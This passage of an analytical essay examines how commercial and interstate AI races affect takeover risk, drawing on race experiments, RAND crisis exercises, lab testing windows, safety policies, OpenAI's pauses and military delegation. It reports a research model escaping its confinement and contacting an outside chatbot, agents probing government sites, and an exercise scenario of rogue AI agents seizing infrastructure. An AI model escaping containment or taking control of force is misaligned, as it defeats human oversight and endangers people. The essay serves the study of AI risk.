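It is hard to tell from leaders' public statements how hazardous they think AI is. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In September Amodei called publicly for pacing, and Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon supported him. Leaders would talk this way if they thought the hazard lay between the two cutoffs, where everyone prefers pacing and nobody wants to begin, but also if they meant to race and wanted to seem responsible. A sacrifice, such as holding back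 a finished model, would distinguish these two cases much better than another statement.

The speed of safety progress is the hardest of the five to measure, because researchers can publish more every year without making the next model any safer. It also has the greatest influence on the answer, because the time safety researchers lose to a race matters only if they would have learned something in that time. If they would have learned almost nothing, the case against rivalry has to depend on secrecy, delegation and the other effects missing from the formal models.

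## Experiments and simulations with people under race conditions

Researchers can test some of the formal models' assumptions about how developers respond to a competitor by observing people in an artificial race. Economists use small payments and strict rules, so they can measure behaviour precisely. Policy researchers give officials an invented crisis, which is closer to the decisions that matter but makes behaviour much harder to measure.

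### A race between two players

The experiment closest to the models is in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han. They paired people online and had each play a company in a technology race, so the experiment concerns commercial rivalry. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them 1 step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps, and then saw each other's choice. The race had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

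Unsafe play also earns 1.4 points more per round than Safe play, whatever the rival does. But it raises the chance that the winner suffers a setback and loses everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum risk of 60 percent, a winner who played Unsafe in half the rounds has a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

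Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that players would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that a player's appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict Unsafe play. But players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they did so. Players in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe significantly more often, 64 percent of the time.

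The payoffs may explain why a high maximum risk had so little effect. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe round is enough to win. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that round carries a 10 percent chance of a setback. The player can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 from playing Safe throughout and splitting the prize. Even players facing the highest risk therefore had a good reason to play Unsafe occasionally.

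After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. They used logistic regression to estimate how each circumstance changed the odds of an Unsafe choice. The clearest pattern was that players became more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. The coefficient is 0.607, so the odds rise by a factor of e^0.607, or about 1.8. A player with a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move by the rival would have a 65 percent chance after an Unsafe one.

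That factor applies to players who had just played Safe. For players who had just played Unsafe, it is about 2.7, although the difference between the two is not statistically significant. The effect is also less certain because in the preregistered regression, which allows for some pairs being more prone to Unsafe play than others, the factor is only 1.3 and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). However, Fernández Domingos and Han point out that people in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments also tend to copy their opponent's last move, which makes the pattern more likely to be real.

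The players behaved more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms, which can respond to a rival's restraint by holding back too, than like the developers in Tan's model. But the players saw each other's choices immediately, and competing AI companies don't. Copying also spreads carelessness as easily as restraint, so we should expect to see copying whether rivalry raises or lowers the risk of AI takeover.

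### Whether falling behind makes people reckless

The experiment's title refers to a second finding, that players take more risks when they are behind. This holds only in some circumstances. The regression includes interaction terms, which let the effect of being ahead depend on what both players did in the previous round. Adding up the coefficients gives four different effects:

| Previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step ahead |
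|---|---|
| Both played Safe | −26% |
| The player chose Safe, the rival Unsafe | −8% |
| The player chose Unsafe, the rival Safe | +19% |
| Both played Unsafe | +23% |

If both players have just played Safe, the one who is behind is more likely to switch to Unsafe. If a player has just played Unsafe, being ahead is associated with slightly more Unsafe play. The 26 percent reduction is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance without each player's first-round choice in the regression. Without the interaction terms, position has no significant effect.

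It is also hard to separate the effect of a player's position from the player's disposition in this game. A player can only get ahead by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival, so the leaders are disproportionately people inclined to play Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han accept that their regressions show associations rather than causes. Giving randomly chosen players a head start would be a much better test. Without such a test, the experiment offers only weak support for the prediction that players who are behind cut corners.

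The researchers also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread by imitation. At a maximum risk of 10 percent, always playing Unsafe does best. At 60 percent, the best strategy is to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90 percent it is to start with Safe and then copy the rival. The simulation roughly reproduces how often people chose Unsafe, but the researchers picked the strategies after they had seen the data, so the match adds little independent evidence.

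### What the experiment leaves out

Every player in the experiment had a rival. The groups faced the same amount of competition but differed in how risky Unsafe play was, so the experiment did not test whether people would have chosen Unsafe less than 56 percent of the time without a competitor.

A setback also took only the winner's earnings, so a player could avoid all danger by letting the rival win. Losing the race would not protect anyone from an AI takeover. If a setback hurt both players, they might take more risks because part of the damage would fall on someone else, or because a careless rival could ruin them however careful they were. They might also take fewer, out of concern for the other player or because both would see a common interest in playing Safe.

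Experiments on tournaments, which economists have run since the 1980s, come closer to measuring the effect of competition. According to Fernández Domingos and Han's review, people often take greater risks when doing so improves their rank, when they are unlikely to win, and when the winner takes more of the prize. If only first place wins a prize, finishing far behind is no worse than finishing just behind, so someone who expects to lose gives up little by gambling. The effect varies with the rules, the players' standing, their gender and whether they won or lost earlier contests.

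These results suggest that winner-takes-all competition encourages risk-taking. However, they mostly compare different kinds of contest with each other rather than with no contest. Players also gamble with their own results and do not endanger everyone else. The results support the contest models' prediction that a race for a single prize is more dangerous than ordinary competition, but they do not establish that rivalry makes a shared catastrophe more likely.

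### Officials in invented crises

Intelligence Rising is a strategy game about a race to advanced AI. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes an early version, which the game's creators had by then run at 30 events. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game usually has four teams representing governments, such as those of China and the United States, and companies, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours. Facilitators have found that all the teams try to gather researchers, computing power and data. They have also found that disruptions to chip supplies slow AI progress without stopping it and make the situation less stable. But it is not surprising that players race, because the designers built the game to resemble a race.

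RAND, an American policy research organisation, runs shorter exercises called "Day After", in which 10 to 16 people spend two hours acting as senior officials who must advise the US president on an AI crisis. The crisis develops in two turns, and the players need no preparation. By October 2025, RAND had held 52 sessions using nine scenarios, according to Rich Girven of its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI.

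One of these scenarios, Two Moonshots, is about rivalry between states. Players learn that China will spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. Then an American company says it has reached AGI and asks the government for support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six sessions. Players often called for investment and looser energy regulation, and looked for ways to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Those who believed the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing normal government procedures.

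In RAND's game, players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. This is not the same as cutting safety tests, but it shows how officials might come to put speed first. Players who emphasised safety would have given up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Both groups had the same rival and the same information, but they disagreed about how large the danger was, which is also what separates racing from pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. However, RAND did not assign these beliefs at random, so the players who feared China may simply favour confrontation in general.

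### Cooperation after an AI escapes

The Robot Insurgency scenario deals directly with loss of control. In the first turn, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, players learn that the attackers are AI agents beyond anyone's control, which have spread around the world and are seizing factories. Another *Infinite Potential* report (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions that RAND ran starting in spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts.

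In all four sessions, once players knew that the AI was acting on its own, they said international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. They also wanted a back channel to Beijing in place before such a crisis. Before they knew this, they discussed treating a Chinese attack as an act of war and moving forces to pre-empt China in the Taiwan Strait. They recognised that the United States could hardly do this while asking China to help contain a rogue AI.

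The first turn is more informative because it suggests how interstate rivalry could raise the risk of takeover. The first attack by a rogue AI may look like an attack by the enemy, and the two governments may spend the crucial days preparing to fight each other. Governments on good terms would have less reason to suspect one another. Players then learn who the attacker is, which removes this problem from the scenario. In a real crisis, the evidence would probably arrive slowly, and each government would have to decide whether to believe the other's account.

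The players' later agreement on cooperation is weaker evidence about whether rivalry raises or lowers the overall risk of AI takeover. A rogue AI that threatens every country gives almost anyone a reason to want help, so the players would probably have agreed in either case. Nobody played the Chinese government, so nobody could refuse the offer, demand something in return or take advantage of American weakness. Smith and colleagues report that players did worry that China and other states would exploit the crisis, and asked for ways to deter them.

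Later exercises have examined how people might misuse AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, and then an equally capable competing model appears with few safeguards. Anyone can download it, so the government loses the influence it had over the first developer. Players disagreed about whether to share threat information only with trusted allies or also with potential adversaries, and international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. A third *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions in the United States, with 119 participants, about an AI-designed virus. These exercises show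 how governments might handle an AI emergency, but an AI that follows a criminal's instructions does not hide from its operators or resist being switched off.

The published exercises on loss of control appear to have had no Chinese players. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* describes unofficial talks in which Chinese and American experts discuss the subject, but experts in such talks do not have to decide under pressure whether to trust the other side.

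### How well such exercises predict what governments do

Girven says that RAND runs its exercises to improve preparedness, not to predict events. They suit that purpose well because several players had held the kind of position they were playing, and the sessions revealed practical gaps, such as the lack of any plan for shutting down infected machines. If officials with relevant experience cannot find a good option in a two-hour exercise, their successors may not find one in a real emergency.

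The exercises have serious weaknesses as forecasts of what officials would choose, though they are better evidence of which choices officials would face. Players lose nothing if they choose badly, and no voters, generals or company executives resist their decisions. They know the session is about AI, so they may suspect a rogue AI much sooner than a real government would. RAND also chose many of them for their experience or interest in AI policy. These conditions probably make the players more willing to cooperate against a rogue AI than the governments they represent would be.

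### The missing experiment

To measure the effect of rivalry, researchers would have to assign people at random to conditions with and without it, and a disaster would have to hurt everyone. Fernández Domingos and Han's game needs only two changes. Each Unsafe choice by either player would raise the probability of a disaster that wipes out both players' earnings, and the way players earn points would differ between conditions:

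| Condition | What each player earns |
|---|---|
| No rivalry | 10 points for each of their own steps |
| Damaging competitor | 10 points for each of their own steps, minus 5 for each of the rival's |
| Contest | 100 points for whoever is ahead at the end |

A fixed payment could even out how much players have to lose. Every condition needs two players so that the researchers don't confuse the effect of rivalry with the effect of having more people who can cause a disaster. In the first two conditions, a step is worth the same to the player who takes it, so any difference between them must come from how the players respond to each other. The last two conditions match the two kinds of competition the formal models disagree about, so the experiment would show how people behave in each.

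Researchers would compare how often each condition ends in disaster. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 50 percent, they would need about 390 pairs in each condition, or roughly 2,300 people across the three conditions. At the rates Fernández Domingos and Han paid, payments to participants would total at most about £16,000. A fourth condition could let players pay to undo some of their rival's progress, as a simple test of deterrence by sabotage.

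Exercises with officials could use the same method. Half the groups could be told that the United States and China are hostile, and the other half that they are on good terms, with everything else in the briefing unchanged. If RAND had divided its first 52 sessions this way, using a single scenario, it could have reliably detected only a difference of about 40 percentage points or more in how often groups chose to cooperate. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total number of simulations in the hundreds, and 200 sessions would be enough to detect a difference of about 20 points. Ideally, Chinese officials would play the same scenario, because cooperation against a rogue AI would depend on both governments.

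## Safety testing and restraint among competing AI developers

AI companies are already in the kind of race that these experiments imitate. They leave a partial record of how long they test new models, what their safety policies allow and when they hold back. Most of that record covers commercial rivalry between American companies, and much of it covers OpenAI, which has announced several pauses and which journalists follow closely.

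### How long testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving safety testers days with its newest models, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, one current tester thought the company should be getting more cautious, not less, as its models improved. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) adds that eight people, all OpenAI staff or outside testers, described the change, and that GPT-4's testers had found some worrying capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tools had made testing faster and that it tested versions close to the final model.

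The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date in May. OpenAI launched the model one day before Google's annual developer conference.

*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, July 2026) reports that some testers outside the AI companies said they too were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks.

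Companies have also held some models back for longer. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit hidden flaws in widely used software. It released a safer version in June, and its head of product management told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

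| Model or period | Time before release | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Six months | People involved, via the Financial Times |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week for catastrophic risks | OpenAI employees, via The Washington Post |
| New OpenAI models, April 2025 | Days, sometimes less than a week | Eight people, via the Financial Times |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | About eight weeks or more from disclosure to a safer version | Public dates |
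| Unnamed companies, July 2026 | Days instead of weeks for some outside testers | Testers, via Axios |

These figures measure different things. Some cover all of a company's testing, others cover only one group of testers, and the figure for Mythos is the time between two announcements. Most also come from people who were unhappy enough to talk to a journalist. They are still good evidence that OpenAI's testing fell from months to days between 2023 and 2025. Competition grew over those two years, but the companies also gained experience and better testing tools, so we cannot determine the cause from the fall alone.

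### What to count as a testing window

A count of days is only part of a useful measure. Four things together describe how much testing a model received:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Days from the final version to release | Further training can change how a model behaves, so earlier tests count for less |
| Which version testers had | Results for an earlier version may not hold for the one that customers use |
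| Outsiders' access and computing power | Two days of full access can allow more tests than ten days on an overloaded connection |
| Tests before internal use | A misaligned AI could do damage before any customer sees it |

Outside evaluators can often do less testing than the number of days they are given suggests. Researchers told Axios that they often share a single connection to the model, which limits how many requests they can send, so they cannot finish large tests before the release. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, attributed both the short testing periods and the poor access to the fact that companies grant access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them.

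OpenAI says it has given outside testers early versions of its models, versions with fewer safeguards, and, in some cases, the models' written reasoning. Testers have more time with an early version but learn less about the final product. A version with fewer safeguards shows what the model could do if the safeguards failed.

Tests before internal use matter most for the risk of AI takeover. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that a clever misaligned model would already cause harm during training or internal testing, which would make public release too late a deadline for safety tests. This worry was theoretical in July 2025, but a year later OpenAI had an example. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how staff began limited use of a model built for very long tasks and saw new kinds of failure that the company's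 tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI then suspended access to the model.

Fewer days of safety testing can mean less care, but automation is another possible explanation, since software can now run overnight what once took a team several weeks. Automation explains only part of the change, because automated tests mostly look for problems that somebody has already thought of. People discovered the failures in OpenAI's long-running model by using it, and testers took two months to discover some of GPT-4's capabilities.

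The other explanation is that companies now release models more often, with smaller changes each time. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, as the newsletter Obsolete noted. A company can reasonably test a minor update less than a new generation, but small changes add up. Suppose a developer used to make one large advance and test it for 180 days, and now makes the same advance in six steps with 10 days of testing each. None of the 10-day tests looks reckless by itself, but total testing time has fallen from 180 days to 60. Researchers should therefore compare testing time with the progress since the last thoroughly tested model.

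### How to isolate the effect of competition

A better test would compare safety-testing windows just before and just after a rival releases a strong model. Suppose the window falls from 20 to 12 days at a developer that has just lost its lead, and from 20 to 17 days over the same months at developers that the release hardly affects. The first developer's window would probably have fallen by about three days anyway, for instance because testing tools improved. Competition would then account for the other five days.

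The AI models in the comparison would need similar capabilities and similar improvements over their predecessors. Otherwise a short testing window might only reflect a minor update, and a long one might only reflect an unusually dangerous model. Leaders and followers also need separate estimates, because the formal models predict that a leader may cut corners when its lead shrinks, and a follower may do so when it is far behind.

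No published study appears to have compared testing windows for releases before and after a rival's launch. Such a study would be difficult because companies seldom state when a model was final and there are few releases to compare. If windows typically vary by two weeks, it would take about 125 releases to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-week difference between the two groups. Five developers with six major releases a year each would need just over four years to produce that many. Detecting a one-week difference in the effect between leaders and followers would take about four times as many releases.

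Companies also expect most of their rivals' releases, so they may shorten testing well in advance. Unexpected releases are therefore more informative. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that his company would "pull up some releases". A leader reacted to a narrower lead by moving faster, as Armstrong and colleagues would expect. Altman did not say that OpenAI would shorten safety testing, and a company can also release a model earlier by dropping features or adding staff. However, the Financial Times published its report on OpenAI's shorter testing windows less than three months later, and TechBriefly names competition from DeepSeek as one reason for them.

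Companies' internal calendars show when they planned to release a model and when they did, so researchers could use them to see how a rival's launch changed the schedule for the same model. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot from November 2026 in which researchers from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire work on site to assess OpenAI's models and safeguards. If OpenAI let them publish planned and actual release dates, and other companies did the same, researchers would need far fewer releases to measure how rivals' launches affect schedules.

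### Policies that depend on what rivals do

Some companies' safety policies take competitors' behavior into account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the lower one, High, until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches the upper one, Critical, also needs safeguards during development. Since April 2025, OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, as Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reports. To do so, OpenAI has to judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, announce it publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

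Some developers' safety commitments depend on what their competitors do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, whether the company adopts the measures described depends partly on whether other developers adopt similar ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists conditions for halting development among the features such policies share.

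The reasoning behind these clauses works better for misuse than for AI takeover. If a rival's model already tells anyone how to attack a power station, a second model that does so may add little danger. But a misaligned model at one company does not make a misaligned model at another less dangerous, because each could escape or gather power on its own. A developer that relaxed its protections against loss of control because a rival had none would add a second risk to the first.

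OpenAI does not appear to have invoked its clause, and its own rules would require it to disclose doing so. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge not to train a model unless it could ensure adequate safeguards in advance. According to TIME, the new policy commits Anthropic to delaying development only if it considers itself the leader in the race and sees a significant risk of catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued that stopping alone would help no one while competitors continued.

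Kaplan's explanation is stronger evidence than shorter testing windows, because a senior executive named competition as a reason for giving up a safety commitment. However, that commitment was a promise about the future, and Anthropic was cautious with Mythos a few months later, so the company did not immediately become less cautious after changing its rules.

Not every looser rule is a response to competitors. OpenAI's April 2025 revision also gave less attention to AI that persuades or manipulates people. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, suspected that the pursuit of revenue was the reason, but a safety researcher outside the company told Fortune (2025) that the change was reasonable because such risks are hard to test before release.

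In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It will be worth checking whether the new framework keeps the clause about rivals.

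### OpenAI's pauses

The best evidence that competitors can restrain themselves comes from OpenAI. On August 18, 2026, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It did so because of the break-in at Hugging Face and early signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on a smaller scale.

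OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company's stricter security has caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it monitors, an expense a less careful rival could avoid. The monitoring need not slow research if the company takes the computing power from customers instead, though it would then give up revenue. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) calculates that extra safety research using computing power taken from customers could greatly reduce takeover risk without delaying any capability.

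OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model found a gap in its confinement and contacted an outside chatbot. The pause covered training, evaluations and any use of its most capable models with tools, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI decided to abandon that model's training and start over, so it lost both time and earlier work. It said it expected to have to pause again.

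The two pauses add up to about 25 days. In Gan's model of a race, a year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a delay of 25 days lowers the odds by about 6 percent. That would reduce an even chance of winning to about 48.5 percent. This estimate overstates the effect of the pauses, because other research and work on products for customers continued in August (Fortune, 2026). It also leaves out the largest run, which stayed on hold for longer.

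OpenAI stayed in the leading group, and by November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model it had held back in August. It probably lost a little by pausing, so the pauses show that a company in a close race can stop for a few weeks, but they are weak evidence of whether it would stop for six months.

OpenAI needed to repair its security before it could safely continue, so it would have had reason to pause even without competitors. A pause after such an alarming failure is therefore only weak evidence that rivalry lowers the risk. The length of a pause is more informative. OpenAI's pauses were short, but nobody knows how long it would have waited without rivals.

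The formal models differ on whether a developer that slows down can expect its rivals to do the same, and competitors' reactions are more direct evidence on that question. Anthropic carried on in August, having said only days before OpenAI's announcement that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that this difference could put the two companies on separate release schedules just as both prepared to sell shares to the public. But Anthropic may have believed that its safeguards were better, in which case its decision was not a refusal to cooperate.

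Competition for staff may have encouraged OpenAI's caution. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety organisation Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already gone. Companies need scarce researchers as much as they need customers, and many of those researchers care about safety. A company with no competitors would have less to fear from losing them, so commercial rivalry can lower the risk in this way.

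### Calls for everyone to slow down

Three weeks before the August pause, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. The number of signatories soon passed 1,200.

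The letter is weak evidence of restraint because the companies gave up nothing. Its signatories asked for the means to slow down later, and no company had to delay a model. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the leadership of at least one company did not see the letter as a threat.

The statement is better evidence about competition, because its signatories see the pressure from inside and some of them set the schedules. They stated that no single company could slow down on its own because of "intense competitive pressure". Yet OpenAI did so within weeks. The statement seems to be true of long delays but not short ones, as we would expect if each week of delay does a company only a little harm.

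Hassabis said in January that he would support a pause if every competitor joined. That fits a trust dilemma better than the prisoner's dilemma described in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. If leaders mean what they say, the companies mainly lack a way to promise restraint and check that everyone keeps to it.

American law makes it harder for developers to coordinate on restraint. Amodei called for slower development in September, and Altman backed him. Their statements helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit, according to TechSpot. Competition law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and an agreement to delay dangerous models can look much the same. Companies might therefore fail to coordinate even if all of them wanted to. A government could remove that obstacle with a law or a formal exemption. OpenAI's *Democratic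 governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, calls for joint action by developers alongside government measures that change their incentives, and promises detailed proposals on pacing soon.

### The White House Accord

The US government has so far chosen a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's name for AI in general. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

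On December 3 the government's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four of the Accord's main goals, which remain nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

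Complying does not put any of the six signatories at a disadvantage to the others, because all of them accept similar burdens. These are also small for companies of this size, and the Accord does not limit how fast they develop AI. Signing it is therefore little evidence of how much a company would sacrifice for safety. It does suggest that companies accept obligations more easily when their competitors accept the same ones.

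The auditors could still produce better evidence. If one of them finds a serious fault shortly before a launch, the company will have to either delay or accept a known risk, perhaps while a rival is about to release its own model. Delaying then would be an act of restraint that put the company at a disadvantage. Auditors could also record when each model was final, which version testers had and how long they had it. Neither kind of evidence will help much if the companies can keep the findings private.

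### From companies to governments

These findings apply only partly to rivalry between states. OpenAI's pauses delayed the company somewhat but hardly delayed the United States, because Anthropic and Google continued. Only a pause by all the leading American companies would reduce the country's lead over China, and no such pause has taken place. OpenAI's pauses therefore don't show whether a government would accept a delay that helps its rival.

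A joint pause of 25 days might be acceptable, since it would use up about 12 percent of the American lead, which African Futures and Innovation put at seven months. But a government that expects superintelligence to decide the balance of power may consider even a small loss too great. Enforcement is also harder between governments than between companies. Washington could order every American company to test its models for at least 60 days, and competition between those companies could not shorten the period, but no higher authority can impose the same rule on both Washington and Beijing.

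Interstate rivalry may also make commercial rivalry more dangerous by discouraging such rules. After OpenAI's second pause became public in September, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", citing its lead over China. However, Condon (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that Trump also thinks fears about AI are overblown. He might have opposed new rules even without a Chinese competitor.

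Testing windows could help separate the effects of commercial and interstate rivalry. An American company loses customers to a strong new model whether the model is American or Chinese, but only a Chinese model raises fears about national security. Researchers could compare how American developers' windows change after Chinese and American releases of similar capability and price. If windows shrink more after the Chinese releases, interstate rivalry probably adds pressure, whereas commercial competition alone can explain an equal reduction.

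## How fast militaries hand decisions to machines

Armed forces answer to governments, so the decisions they leave to machines are more direct evidence about interstate rivalry than AI companies' schedules are. Delegation matters for AI takeover because it gives an AI system standing access to force, which a misaligned AI would otherwise have to get by hacking, theft or persuasion. It also removes people who could refuse an order or notice that something is wrong. An AI that already controls the weapons needs far fewer people to go along with it than a general who wants to seize power, who needs thousands of soldiers, some of whom may refuse or warn others.

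Delegation can also be hard to reverse. An army that has reorganised itself around an AI planning system may still be able to switch it off, but doing so during a war would mean fighting without it while the enemy keeps its own.

### Drones and planning agents

Public debate is mostly about autonomous weapons, which Human Rights Watch (2026) describes as systems that select and attack targets without human intervention. Many of these have a narrow role, such as a drone that guides itself through its final approach to a target and so controls one warhead for perhaps half a minute.

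A general-purpose AI agent at a headquarters might read intelligence, draft orders and assign units, so it could influence every strike in a campaign. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI to their command systems, including those for nuclear weapons. The article warns that commanders under pressure may have little time to think and may choose from a menu of options written by an algorithm. They would still make the decision, but only among the options the system gave them.

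A planning agent that only gives advice may matter more for takeover risk than a drone that attacks by itself. Any measure of delegation therefore has to record both how much a system is allowed to do without a person and how much it could do with its authority if it pursued its own aims.

### A scale of delegation

The first of these can be put on a scale with four steps:

| Step | What the machine does | What an auditor could observe |
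|---|---|---|
| Advice | Offers information or options, and a person decides | Rules on who must write the order; how often officers choose something the machine did not suggest |
| Approval | Proposes an action and waits for consent | Review time per proposal; share of proposals that officers refuse |
| Veto | Acts unless a person stops it | Time allowed for stopping it; how often people do so; whether the stop command works when communications fail |
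| Action without review | Acts before anyone can intervene | Waivers that permit this; limits on place, time and target; whether people can still switch the system off |

Militaries often call the approval step having a "human in the loop" and the veto step having a human "on the loop".

Written rules give a system's official place on the scale, but the time people have to review each decision can show that its actual place is different. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, mentions media reports that the US military aims to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. If 50 officers shared that work, each would have three minutes per decision. Ten officers would have 36 seconds each, which is hardly enough to check where a target is, let alone who is inside. The machine would then in practice be acting without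 review, even though the officers formally approved every strike.

The rate at which people override a machine is harder to interpret. Officers who reject 1 percent of its proposals may have an excellent machine or may have stopped paying attention. Comparing the override rate with the machine's error rate can help distinguish these cases. If tests show that 5 percent of proposals are wrong, officers who reject 1 percent catch at most one error in five. An auditor could also insert false proposals into an exercise and count how many the officers catch.

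Outsiders can read some of the written rules, but militaries rarely publish review times or override rates. The public record therefore shows more about what armed forces permit than about what they do.

### American rules and plans

The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons or, contrary to what many people believe, require a human in the loop. A Pentagon organisation that wants to develop such a weapon must pass a demanding review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption. Its main principle is that people must exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has never had a clear definition.

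The Pentagon revised its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023 and spelled out the review procedure. Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the revision an inadequate response to the risks. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense (2023) that the clearer procedure was probably meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light", because they would now know which criteria to satisfy. At the time, it was unclear whether any weapon had ever gone through the review. A written rule can speed up delegation as well as restrain it, so counting rules would be a poor measure of caution.

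The directive, the best-known American rule on military autonomy, also has gaps where takeover risk is greatest. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that it does not cover early research and field experiments, and DefenseScoop (2023) reported that it does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities. An AI agent that can break into computer networks is much better placed than a drone to spread or gather resources. Other policies govern cyber operations, but outsiders know less about how those policies treat autonomy.

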